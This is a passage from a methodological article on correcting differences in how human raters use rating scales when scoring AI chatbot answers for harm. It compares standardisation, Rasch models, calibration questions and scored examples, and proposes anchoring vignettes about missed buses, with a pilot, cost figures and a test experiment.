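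Giving each rater a random selection of answers reduces this problem if the selection is large. Suppose the answers' levels have a standard deviation of 20 points and each score has a random error of 18. A rater's average over 50 answers will typically be off by √((20² + 18²) / 50), or 3.8 points. Over ten answers, it will typically be off by 8.5 points. That is more than the typical offset of 7.9 points that Benjamin and colleagues found, so standardising would add more error than it removed. In PRISM, the selection wasn't random because participants wrote their own messages.

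One very bad answer can also distort the scores of the others. If Luis had given 5, 60 and 70, his average would be 45 and his standard deviation 35, so his 60 would become 0.43, while Hana's 60 became −1. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found this kind of effect in simulations with real data from WMT, a yearly conference that ranks translation systems. Adding an unusually good or bad system could change the ranking of the rest.

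Having all raters score a shared batch solves the problem of unequal selections. For WMT 2022, several annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100, and *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* examined how each annotator used the scale. If Hana's and Luis's averages and standard deviations came from such a batch, it wouldn't matter which chatbot each of them scored afterwards. The batch would then work like a set of vignettes, but without items chosen because people perceive them alike.

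With or without a shared batch, standardising gives every rater the same average score. If one rater sees more harm than others in everything they read, their standardised scores no longer show it. Benjamin and colleagues object to the method because it mixes up differences in scale use with real differences in what people want to report. Standardising doesn't reduce random error either. According to *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), earlier researchers concluded that each translation needs at least 15 ratings from non-experts before the scores correlate well with the truth.

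### The many-facet Rasch model

Rasch models come from educational testing, where they place students and exam questions on one scale. The many-facet version, which John Linacre published in 1989, adds the people who do the marking. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, used it to measure how hateful social media comments are. Their raters answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group and whether it called for violence. The model is

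log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ_n − δ_i − α_j − τ_k

P_k is the probability that rater j chooses category k when answering question i about comment n, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the category just below. The other terms are:

- θ_n, the hate speech score of the comment
- δ_i, the difficulty of the question, which is higher for "calls for genocide" than for "disrespectful"
- α_j, the severity of the rater
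- τ_k, the step from category k − 1 to category k

Because α has a minus sign, a rater with higher severity gives lower hate ratings. If the other three terms add up to 1, a rater with a severity of 0 picks the higher of two neighbouring categories 73% of the time, and a rater with a severity of 1 picks it half the time.

High "severity" means low scores, so it has the opposite sign to an offset. The word can mislead, because a severe rater of hate speech lets more comments pass, since they need more convincing before they call something hateful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same kind of model to ratings of the quality of summaries, where a severe rater is one who is hard to please.

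The model can't work if raters have no comments in common. Suppose Hana and Luis have read different comments. Adding 1 to Hana's severity and 1 to the score θ of every comment she read leaves every probability unchanged, so she may be a severe rater of hateful comments or a lenient rater of mild ones. If they have both read a comment, its θ is the same for both, so the difference between their answers shows the difference in their severity. A third rater who shares some comments with each of them can also link them, but every additional link adds error.

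Kennedy and colleagues planned their survey around these links. In August and September 2019, 11,143 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, rated 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Each person read 26 comments. Six came from a common reference set and covered its six levels of severity, from mild to extreme. The other 20 came in groups of four, and each group went to four different people. This design connected all the raters in one network and ensured that nobody saw only mild or only extreme comments.

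The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comments' scores and the raters' severities, meaning that random error made up about 6% of the variation in each. A rater who reads 26 comments gives up to 260 answers, so a precise estimate of their severity is plausible. But the ten answers about one comment aren't independent. Someone who misses a joke may get all ten wrong in the same direction, and answers to the questions about violence and genocide correlated at 0.93. The model treats the ten answers as independent, so the real reliability is probably lower.

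The team then trained a language model to predict the ten answers from a comment's text and the rater's severity. Hate scores calculated from its predictions correlated at 0.843 with the Rasch scores, compared with 0.839 for a model that predicted the scores directly. A model can evidently learn corrected scores, but this comparison can't test the correction itself because the corrected scores were also the target.

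Kennedy and colleagues conclude that two people with very different severities should give different answers to the same question, although researchers commonly judge a dataset by how often raters agree. The model depends on each rater being self-consistent. This makes it better suited to subjective judgements than a majority vote, which treats the minority as wrong.

However, the model doesn't identify why a rater's scores are low. α, which Kennedy and colleagues also call the rater's "perspective", covers both someone who perceives little hate in the comments and someone who perceives plenty but avoids the upper categories. Like Aldrich and McKelvey's model for political candidates, the model treats any consistent difference between raters as a property of the rater and removes it. It also gives each rater a single number and uses the same steps τ_k for everyone, so it can't represent raters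 like Tom, who squeezes his scores into half the slider. Such raters fit the model poorly. Kennedy and colleagues used fit statistics, among other checks, to remove raters who seemed to give poor-quality answers, which could also exclude people with unusual but sincere opinions.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applies the method to human ratings of AI outputs to separate the quality of the output from the severity of the rater.

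### Language models on a human scale

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the hate speech data to compare language models with people. They had nine models answer the same ten questions about the 70 reference comments, each of which had more than 200 human ratings. They then fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values estimated from people, and estimated only the models' severities and category steps.

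All nine models had a lower severity than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. GPT-5.4 was closest to the median, at −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was furthest, at −1.27. Compared with a person whose severity is zero, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring categories are about 1.2 times as high for GPT-5.4 and 3.6 times as high for Llama. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be closer to people in severity (severity correlated with a general index of capability at 0.52, p = 0.0015).

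A single severity doesn't describe these models well. All nine were even more willing than their overall severity predicts to say that a comment contained hate speech, but most were less willing to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. When a comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language, 65% of human raters called it dehumanising, compared with 22% of the models. About 88% of each group called a comment about disabled people violent, but 75% of people and only 11% of models considered it genocidal. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the severe questions more literally. Raising a model's severity to the human median would correct its answers about hate speech in general but make its answers about genocide worse.

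The models' severity also varied with the group under attack. The researchers tested this on 5,990 comments by adding a term for each combination of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicts, and mostly flagged comments about gay people less readily. A similar term could also capture Leila's view of jokes about accents. But each model rated thousands of comments, while Kennedy and colleagues' human raters read 26 each. Estimating this pattern for one person would take far more ratings than most projects collect.

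The layout of the questionnaire can change a rater's severity. Reversing the questions, so that genocide came first and sentiment last, lowered GPT-OSS 120B's odds of giving a more hateful answer by 46%. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable of the nine models. People may react differently, but *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* also found that small features of the interface can influence human annotators. A correction estimated in one format may therefore not apply in another.

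The study also found a problem that measuring agreement between raters would not have revealed. The models agreed well on the question about violence, scoring 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But their category steps were out of order, meaning that at least one of the five answer categories was not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Merging some categories would lose little information.

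Sachdeva and Boudol concede that the method requires a lot of work. Researchers have to define the quality in detail, write several questions that cover its whole range, and check that they work as intended. The human scale also isn't neutral, because it represents American crowd workers in 2019. A model with a severity of −0.5 may detect hate that those workers missed, or it may flag harmless comments, and the Rasch model can't distinguish between the two.

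### Questions with the same answer for everyone

Benjamin and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by asking people about things they have no reason to disagree about. The calibration questions in their survey of about 3,350 people included nine vignettes and nine questions about pictures. The picture questions asked how dark a circle was, how curvy some lines were and how large a region was on a map of an invented continent.

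The correction has two parameters per person, a shift and a stretch:

score − 60 = shift + stretch × (w − 60)

Here w is the score that the average person would give. The stretch is a slope, and the shift is an offset measured at 60 instead of zero, because people's scores fanned out around roughly that point. For example, someone with a shift of 8 and a stretch of 0.5 gives 78 where the average person gives 80, and 58 where the average person gives 40. Measured this way, shift and stretch are uncorrelated, so knowing that someone scores high doesn't help predict how widely they spread their scores.

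Pictures have a clear advantage over vignettes. Leila and Mark disagree about jokes, but they probably agree about how dark a circle is, so a correction based on circles won't treat her opinion of jokes as a habit in how she uses the scale. Screens differ in brightness and people differ in eyesight, but these differences are unlikely to be related to raters' politics or culture.

This method works only if a person's habits in rating circles carry over to the subject of the study. Benjamin and colleagues tested this with 701 people who answered 388 calibration questions on 60 topics. About three fifths of the variance in scale use was general across topics, and the rest was specific to a topic. Even perfect knowledge of someone's general habit would therefore reduce the typical difference in scale use by only about 37%, since the square root of the remaining two fifths is 0.63. Nobody has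 tested harm ratings in this way, so it would be unwise to expect a larger reduction for them.

People's average scores for the vignettes correlated at 0.39 with their average ratings of their own lives, compared with 0.12 for the pictures. That may be because the vignettes were closer in subject to those ratings and captured more of the relevant rating habits. But people may also have filled gaps in the descriptions with details from their own lives, as they were instructed to do. A happy person would then give the vignettes higher scores, and the correction would remove some of their real happiness from their ratings. The results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

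As with height, correcting people's 0–100 ratings of their own weight brought them closer to an independent answer. The standardised regression coefficient rose from 0.40 to 0.91, though removing random error again accounts for part of the increase. In the survey's main results, correcting for scale use hardly changed how life satisfaction was related to characteristics such as income and marriage, but it changed several of the results for anxiety. The estimated variance of people's well-being fell by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from removing random error, and the rest from removing differences in scale use.

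In November 2025, The Unjournal, which publishes expert evaluations of research, released two reviews of this work by Benjamin and colleagues. Both reviewers gave it 95 out of 100 overall. Kaiser (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being"*, called it a major methodological innovation but wanted more diverse and reliable samples. Prati (2025), in *Evaluation 2* of the same paper, was just as enthusiastic but worried about the number of questions the method adds. Few surveys have room for 18 more, and it is unclear how well the correction works with two or three. Prati suspects that this burden is one reason why anchoring vignettes haven't been widely adopted in 20 years.

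This objection is serious when correcting individual raters, but it matters less when comparing large groups, where random errors average out. Unlike survey respondents, AI raters often work on the same project for weeks, so a developer could spread the questions out. Stretches are more stable than shifts, with 89% of their variance persisting over about seven weeks. A developer could therefore reuse old data on how widely someone spreads their scores, but would need fresh data on how high they score.

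In *Comments on Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity*, Kaiser (2026) proposed repeating the analysis with different sets of calibration questions. Stable results would suggest that people perceive the questions roughly alike. The same check would be useful for harm ratings. If a correction based on pictures and one based on short texts gave very different results, at least one of them would be measuring something other than scale use. Kaiser also asked whether the findings hold across cultures, which a survey of American online workers can't show.

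### Showing raters examples with scores

A developer can also try to get raters to use the scale the same way from the start. *Goldilocks* (Chen, Weld and Zhang, 2021) placed examples on the slider, at the positions that earlier annotators or the researchers had given them. A rater judging a new comment can see where other comments belong and put the new one between them.

The team tested this with crowd workers on three tasks: how toxic a Wikipedia comment is, how filling a pictured meal would be, and how old the person in a portrait is. One group saw a slider with labels such as "Somewhat Toxic", or ages in years for the portraits. The other group saw seven examples instead of labels. Ten people in each group scored every item. The table shows how much they disagreed, as the average standard error on a scale from 0 to 1.

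| Task | Labels | Examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.073 | 0.064 | −13% |
| How filling a meal is | 0.064 | 0.055 | −13% |
| Age | 0.028 | 0.044 | +61% |

All three changes were statistically significant. With ten raters per item, the toxicity figures correspond to a typical spread between individual raters of about 23 points out of 100 with labels and 20 with examples, so most of the disagreement remained.

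Examples made the age ratings much worse because people already share a scale for age. The label "40" is clearer than a photograph of someone who may be 40 or 50. Chen and colleagues conclude that examples help where people have no common understanding of the scale, and that developers should show them alongside labels, not in place of them. Harm and helpfulness resemble toxicity more than age in this respect.

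The full version of Goldilocks also asks raters for a range instead of a single point. They first move a handle up from the bottom until they can no longer say that the new item is above the nearest example, then move a second handle down from the top in the same way. The width of the range shows how uncertain the rater is about the item, but it was almost unrelated to how much raters disagreed with each other. Raters disagreed about which meals were not very filling, for instance, but each seemed fairly sure.

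Rating ten comments, including the training, took a median of about ten minutes with ranges and four minutes with an ordinary labelled slider. For meals, the times were seven and five minutes. Some of the extra time went into giving the ranges, so just showing examples should take less time.

Displayed examples train raters toward a standard instead of measuring the one they already have, as vignettes do. In the toxicity result, the examples may have clarified what the numbers mean, or raters may have copied the positions they saw. For example, if Leila sees a joke about accents at 30 on the slider, she might put a similar joke at 35, although she would otherwise have given it 50. Raters would agree more, but nobody could recover her objection from the data. If she had instead scored both jokes without seeing anyone else's score, the developer would have her own opinion of each and could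 decide later whether to correct for it. The developer could also undo a statistical correction as long as the raw scores still existed.

This isn't a problem if the raters' job is to apply the company's own standard. Scored examples then serve as instructions, and are probably more useful than a paragraph defining "moderately harmful". They are a poor choice when the raters are meant to show what a community thinks, because whoever scored the examples has already answered part of the question.

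### What vignettes add

| Method | Main assumption | Extra cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardising | All raters received equally good and equally varied answers, and differ only in scale use | None | Large, randomly assigned batches |
| Many-facet Rasch model | Consistent differences on shared items are severity, and everyone has the same category steps | Shared items, usually several questions per item, statistical expertise | Large projects with many raters and graded questions |
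| Picture calibration questions | Habits with pictures carry over to AI answers | Many short questions per rater | Comparing groups on subjects where any written example would be contested |
| Displayed examples | The scores on display are the right standard | Choosing and scoring the examples, more reading for raters | Raters who apply the company's guidelines |
| Anchoring vignettes | Raters perceive the vignettes alike and score them as they score other answers | Writing and testing the vignettes, several ratings per rater | Raters who score different answers and whose opinions should count |

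Vignettes are most useful for data like PRISM, where people scored different answers on subjects they chose, without guidelines on what to think. Standardising would not distinguish strict raters from people who received poor answers. Showing examples would have influenced the opinions the project wanted to collect. Having people rate pictures would not reveal habits they have only when judging text. A Rasch model could link the participants if they all scored some of the same answers, but if those answers were controversial, it would count differences of opinion about them as differences in severity.

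Combining two of the methods can solve that last problem. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed some of their model's values in advance and estimated the rest. A developer could similarly estimate each rater's severity only from vignettes with plain, uncontested content, then hold it fixed when analysing the other answers. Carl would then get a low severity, which would also correct his scores for jokes. Leila would get an average severity and keep her higher score for the joke.

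## How would vignettes be built into a rating pipeline, and how would they be tested?

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which anchoring vignettes corrected people's ratings of AI outputs, so any pipeline that includes them is still a proposal.

The closest trial, reported in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), used language models to score other AI agents' answers from 1 to 5. The researchers marked the two ends of the scale with answers that a benchmark lists as correct or incorrect. When they tested these anchors before relying on them, the judges gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and incorrect ones 2.32. When the judges also received the right answer for reference, the averages moved to 4.90 and 1.60, more than doubling the gap. The researchers used the scores given with the reference to define the scale, but had the judges rate the experimental answers without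 it.

That choice makes response consistency doubtful, because the judges scored the anchors and the target items under different conditions. With the two-vignette formula, a correct answer that gets 3.91 without the reference would be corrected to (3.91 − 1.60) / (4.90 − 1.60) = 0.70, although correct answers are supposed to define level 1. The judges may have been unsure which answers were correct, which is a different problem from how they use the scale. Testing the anchors first is still a good idea for human raters.

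Many projects already have several raters score some of the same items. The guidelines for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) have two raters score the same ten AI responses on several criteria from 0 to 3, then discuss every disagreement of at least two points. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators scored the same five conversations on eight criteria, then met with a moderator to agree on what the criteria meant. Discussion can clear up a misread instruction, which vignettes can't do. But after such a meeting, the raters' opinions are no longer independent. Ratings of ordinary responses are also weak evidence of how raters use the scale, because raters may honestly disagree about the responses themselves.

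### Three wrong bus times

Suppose a company asks people to score chatbot answers for harm from 0 to 100 and blocks any answer with an average above 50. It first has to choose one kind of harm, because "harm" can mean danger, lost money or insult. The company could ask how much practical damage the answer would do to someone who relied on it, and give disrespect a separate scale. A question about how "good" an answer is would also mix different qualities. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 mostly technical AI users how they judge a model's outputs, and correctness mattered to 92%, clarity to 59% and fit with their own work to 41%. According to *Anchoring Vignettes*, writing the vignettes often reveals that a question combines several dimensions, so it makes sense to draft them before settling the question's wording.

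In each vignette, a user pastes in a bus timetable, mentions where they are going and asks when the morning bus leaves. The timetable lists 8:10, but the chatbot answers 8:40. In the mildest version the user is meeting a friend for coffee, in the middle one they have a job interview, and in the most severe one they are due for an operation after waiting nine months. The chatbot's answer is identical in all three, so its length and style can't cause differences between their scores.

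Raters need no special knowledge to notice the mistake, because the timetable is in front of them. V-Dem (2018) gives a similar reason for including vignettes in its surveys of country experts. The vignettes contain everything needed to answer, and all the experts can rate the same ones.

*Anchoring Vignettes* recommends writing more vignettes for the part of the scale where fine distinctions matter, here around 50. An extreme anchor can waste many comparisons. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studied evaluations in which an AI judge compares every model's answers with those of one fixed anchor model. When the anchor was o3, it beat all the other models on about 500 of 750 samples, so about two thirds of the comparisons were no help in telling the other models apart.

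A language model could write the first drafts of the vignettes, but people would have to check their order. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 turn each of 5,692 requests into 11 versions, from harmless to clearly harmful. For the 150 prompts they selected, the intended harm level and people's harm scores had a rank correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, a model can produce prompts that range in severity, but any three of them may be in the wrong order. People disagreed most about levels 0.4 to 0.8, where this company needs its anchors, so it has good reason to use bus times instead of the sensitive subjects in PluriHarms.

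### The pilot

The company might draft 12 vignettes and have 200 of its raters score them, mixed in random order with ordinary answers. It would drop the vignettes that raters often tie or put in the wrong order, and check how much the estimated offsets change with fewer vignettes.

The company should also interview about ten raters from each language, country or other group it wants to compare, and ask what they think will happen to the user next. In a place where hospitals rebook patients within days, a rater may see the missed operation as a nuisance. Elsewhere, a rater may imagine the user waiting another nine months. Both would rank the operation above the coffee, so checking the order would not reveal the difference. If the interviews reveal it, the company could choose another destination.

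The company can also use the pilot to decide whether a correction is worthwhile, by estimating the variance of the offsets (T) and the variance of the random error in one score (S). With J vignettes per rater, the shrunken correction should reduce the squared error in a score by k × T, where k = T / (T + S/J) as before. Raj used a similar formula, with a second term for the slope, to forecast the benefit of individual calibration. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual improvement in four datasets of continuous ratings. If T is close to zero, the company can stop after the pilot.

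### Hiding the vignettes in the work

Each batch of 50 answers would contain three unlabelled vignettes at random positions. *Anchoring Vignettes* warns that people who see a set in order may feel bound by an unusual first score. King and colleagues often shuffled two sets together, and a company with two scales could do the same.

Vignettes can also affect the ratings that follow. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) uses a different kind of vignette to bring people's own experience to mind before they annotate. Participants read about a contested situation, such as a town hall meeting on housing for migrants, and an AI interviewer then asks them about it. An anchoring vignette on that subject might have a similar effect by accident, though one about a missed bus probably wouldn't.

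Raters should see some vignettes again weeks later. A rater who scores all of them ten points higher has probably changed how they use the scale, while a rater whose scores move in both directions is just inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated items is informative, though they leave open how many are needed. When Raj used people's earlier PRISM scores to predict their later ones, individual calibration reduced the error by 7.55%, almost as much as when the scores were split at random. Scoring habits were therefore fairly stable during that project, but paid raters may work for much longer.

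### Three raters and one cut-off

Greta, Dan and Yusuf have each finished one batch. The last column contains the pilot averages, which represent the average rater.

| | Greta | Dan | Yusuf | Average rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed coffee | 30 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| Missed interview | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Missed operation | 75 | 95 | 75 | 70 |
| Mean | 55 | 65 | 45 | 45 |
| Estimated offset | +10 | +20 | 0 | |

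A positive offset means a rater gives higher scores than the average rater. With the variances from the survey by Benjamin and colleagues (62 for offsets and 324 for random error) and three vignettes, k is 62 / (62 + 324/3), or about 0.37. The company therefore subtracts 3.7 points from Greta's scores, 7.4 from Dan's and nothing from Yusuf's.

All three then score an answer that gives the wrong deadline for appealing against a parking fine.

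| | Greta | Dan | Yusuf | Average | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 58 | 60 | 38 | 52 | Block |
| Corrected | 54.3 | 52.6 | 38 | 48.3 | Allow |

The correction lowers every average from these three raters by 3.7 points, so it changes the decision only for answers with a raw average between 50 and 53.7. For those answers, the new decision isn't much more reliable than the old one, because an average of three scores is typically off by about 11 points with or without the correction. The company would do better to send answers near the cut-off to more raters. The correction is more useful for keeping answers from being systematically blocked more often when they happen to go to people like Greta and Dan.

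Three vignettes are also very few. In Raj's tests, shrunken calibration did worse than a common calibration with about three ratings per person, and better with five or more. Raj estimated a slope as well as an offset, and three ratings barely determine a line, so correcting only the offset may work with fewer ratings. But the company can easily wait for a second batch, which raises k to 0.54. After five batches, k is 0.74.

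The company then compares the corrected scores with the safety threshold, or uses them to train a reward model that learns from scores. A reward model that learns only from choices should be trained on the original choices. The company should keep the pilot averages fixed as its reference. If it recalculated them for each new group of raters, a cut-off of 50 would mean something different whenever the workforce changed.

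A scale with only a few categories needs thresholds instead of offsets. Pemstein and colleagues describe how V-Dem estimates a separate set of thresholds for each expert and the typical size of that expert's errors, so that erratic experts count for less. They point out that five experts may all choose "mostly respected" for a country without agreeing about it.

The raw ratings should stay in the dataset, together with the date, the language and the version of each vignette. V-Dem publishes its experts' individual ratings so that others can analyse them differently. Keeping the raw ratings is especially important for raters who have given few of them, because shrinkage pulls their estimates hardest towards the average. If these raters come mostly from an underrepresented group, that group's scores may remain largely uncorrected. Raj recommends auditing minority raters separately when decisions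 depend on unusual raters.

### What would it cost?

Three vignettes per 50 answers add 6% to the number of ratings. Checks of this size are already common. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), each participant rated 50 sentences plus two attention checks. PluriHarms participants were paid $15 an hour and typically took 65 minutes to rate 150 prompts and fill in questionnaires. Nine vignettes about as long as those prompts would have added at most four minutes, or about a dollar per person. Full chatbot answers and the vignettes that match them would both take longer to read, so the relative increase in time would be similar.

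For a project with 100,000 ratings, the vignettes add 6,000 more, and the pilot, in which 200 people each rate 12 draft vignettes, adds another 2,400. Writing, interviews and analysis cost extra.

The company could spend the same 6% on ordinary ratings. Under the assumptions of the last example, if five people score each answer, 6% more ratings would reduce the typical error of an answer's average score by 2.9%. A correction based on three vignettes would reduce it by 3.0%, and one based on 15 vignettes by 6.2%. Vignettes are therefore hardly better than extra ratings for crowd workers who do one batch and leave. They become worthwhile when people stay for several batches, or when different people rate the outputs of two models. In the second case, more ratings from the same people would not remove their offsets.

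### When raters see the same bus again

Raters who stay for several batches are also more likely to recognise the vignettes. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), researchers hired four annotators for eight weeks at about 20 hours a week. An annotator who spent half a minute on each item would rate 19,200 items. If each of the three bus stories appeared once in every 50 items, the annotator would see each story 384 times.

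The company should therefore use most of its vignettes in the first few batches and add only occasional ones later. It should prepare versions with trains, ferries and other destinations, and pilot each one separately. To check whether memory affects scores, it can compare a rater's scores for old and new versions that had the same average in the pilot. It should also tell raters at the start that some items will return, that it uses them to compare how people score, and that they never affect pay. This is fairer than hiding the practice and gives raters less reason to guess which score the company wants.

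Each criterion needs its own set of vignettes. With eight criteria, as in the study of voice agents, three vignettes per criterion would add 24 items to every 50 that raters score, an increase of 48%. A company would probably correct only the scores that determine whether it blocks an answer or that strongly affect training.

Translation adds cost and risk. V-Dem translates its questions into French, Russian and Spanish, and 19% of its experts answer in one of those languages. Bilingual raters can help test a translation by scoring both versions several weeks apart. Until a translation passes such a test, it is safer to compare raters only with others who used the same language.

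Every rater also sees each vignette, so disturbing content is a bigger problem there than in ordinary items. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) cites earlier research in which 62.3% of raters said labelling toxic text was worse for their well-being than other language work. Its own raters could skip tasks, but only after reading the conversation, so skipping did not fully protect them. *Directed Social Regard* obtained separate ethics approvals and signed consent because its texts could be toxic. The bus vignettes avoid the problem by describing serious consequences without disturbing language, which is harder to do on a scale for disrespect. Raters would need a warning and the option to skip. Those who skip may be the people the content affects most, so the company can't treat their missing scores as random.

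### An experiment that could settle it

The company could randomly assign 800 raters to four equal groups and test a different correction in each. Everyone would rate 250 ordinary answers in five batches, plus 15 extra items, so that all the groups cost the same.

| Group | The 15 further items | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Three vignettes per batch | Shrunken offsets |
| Standardisation | More ordinary answers | Each rater's average and standard deviation |
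| Rasch | Ordinary answers that everyone in the group scores | Severity estimated from the shared answers |
| No correction | More ordinary answers | None |

Within each group, half the raters should get a random selection of answers, and the other half should get answers mostly from one chatbot. Standardisation should easily outperform vignettes when the selection is random. If the answers' levels have a standard deviation of 20 points, a rater's average over 265 random answers is typically off by 1.7 points, whereas a correction based on 15 vignettes typically leaves an offset of 4 points. An experiment with only random selections would miss cases like Hana and Luis's, in which standardisation removes a real difference between chatbots.

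For a fair comparison, the Rasch group should also use a version of the model with separate thresholds for each rater, fitted after dividing the slider into a few categories. *VetScore* (2026) fitted a related model to ratings of how harmful claims about animal health could be, and found that the annotators were mostly similar in their general sensitivity to harm but differed substantially in their thresholds.

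At the end, all 800 raters would score the same 40 new answers, 20 from each of two chatbots. None of the corrections may use these scores. Because the same people rate both chatbots, their offsets cancel, and the average gap between the chatbots is a reliable standard. To imitate a comparison between different raters, the researchers would take 20 people's scores for the first chatbot and 20 other people's scores for the second, apply the correction, and check how close the gap comes to the standard. They would repeat this with many random selections of raters. If raters differ only in their offsets, the typical error should be about 2.8 points for raw scores and 1.8 for scores corrected with 15 vignettes.

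A correction could pass this test by removing differences of opinion along with differences in how raters use the scale. Some of the 40 answers should therefore be ones that raters are likely to disagree about, such as one that encourages a parent to let a nine-year-old take the bus alone. After scoring all the answers, each rater would choose whether this answer or one that gives the wrong bus time before a job interview would do more damage. A rater's offset can't affect that choice. After correction, raters who chose the advice to the parent should still score it higher, on average, than raters who chose the wrong bus time. If the gap between the two groups is smaller than it was in the raw scores, the correction is probably removing a difference of opinion.

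The vignettes need a test of equivalence across languages, countries and occupations. The distance test can't detect a group that perceives all three bus stories as more harmful by the same amount, so half the vignette group should also score a second set on another subject, such as parcels that arrive late. If German speakers have an average offset of 8 points on the bus stories and 0 on the parcel stories, at least one set measures something other than a general habit with the scale. Agreement between the sets would be reassuring, though German speakers could still perceive both sets differently from other raters.

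To test the effect on training, the researchers would train a reward model on each group's scores and compare its rankings of new answers with the choices of people who weren't involved in the training, because testing it on corrected scores would be circular. They should train each model several times, since a single run can do well by chance. When Raj trained new models on corrected labels, one of the two results came from a single run and the other was an average of seven runs.

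The researchers should decide before the experiment which results would count against vignettes. Raters may barely differ in their offsets, in which case a pilot would be enough and the company would not need vignettes in every batch. *Anchoring the Experts* (Bakker, Edwards and colleagues, 2014) found only limited differences between countries in how experts placed political parties. If offsets do differ, vignettes would fail if, among the raters with unequal selections of answers, they gave an estimate of the gap between the chatbots that was no more accurate than the one from raw scores. They would be unnecessary if the Rasch group's estimate were just as accurate and kept people's disagreements about the contested answers equally well, since ordinary shared answers are much easier to find than good vignettes.
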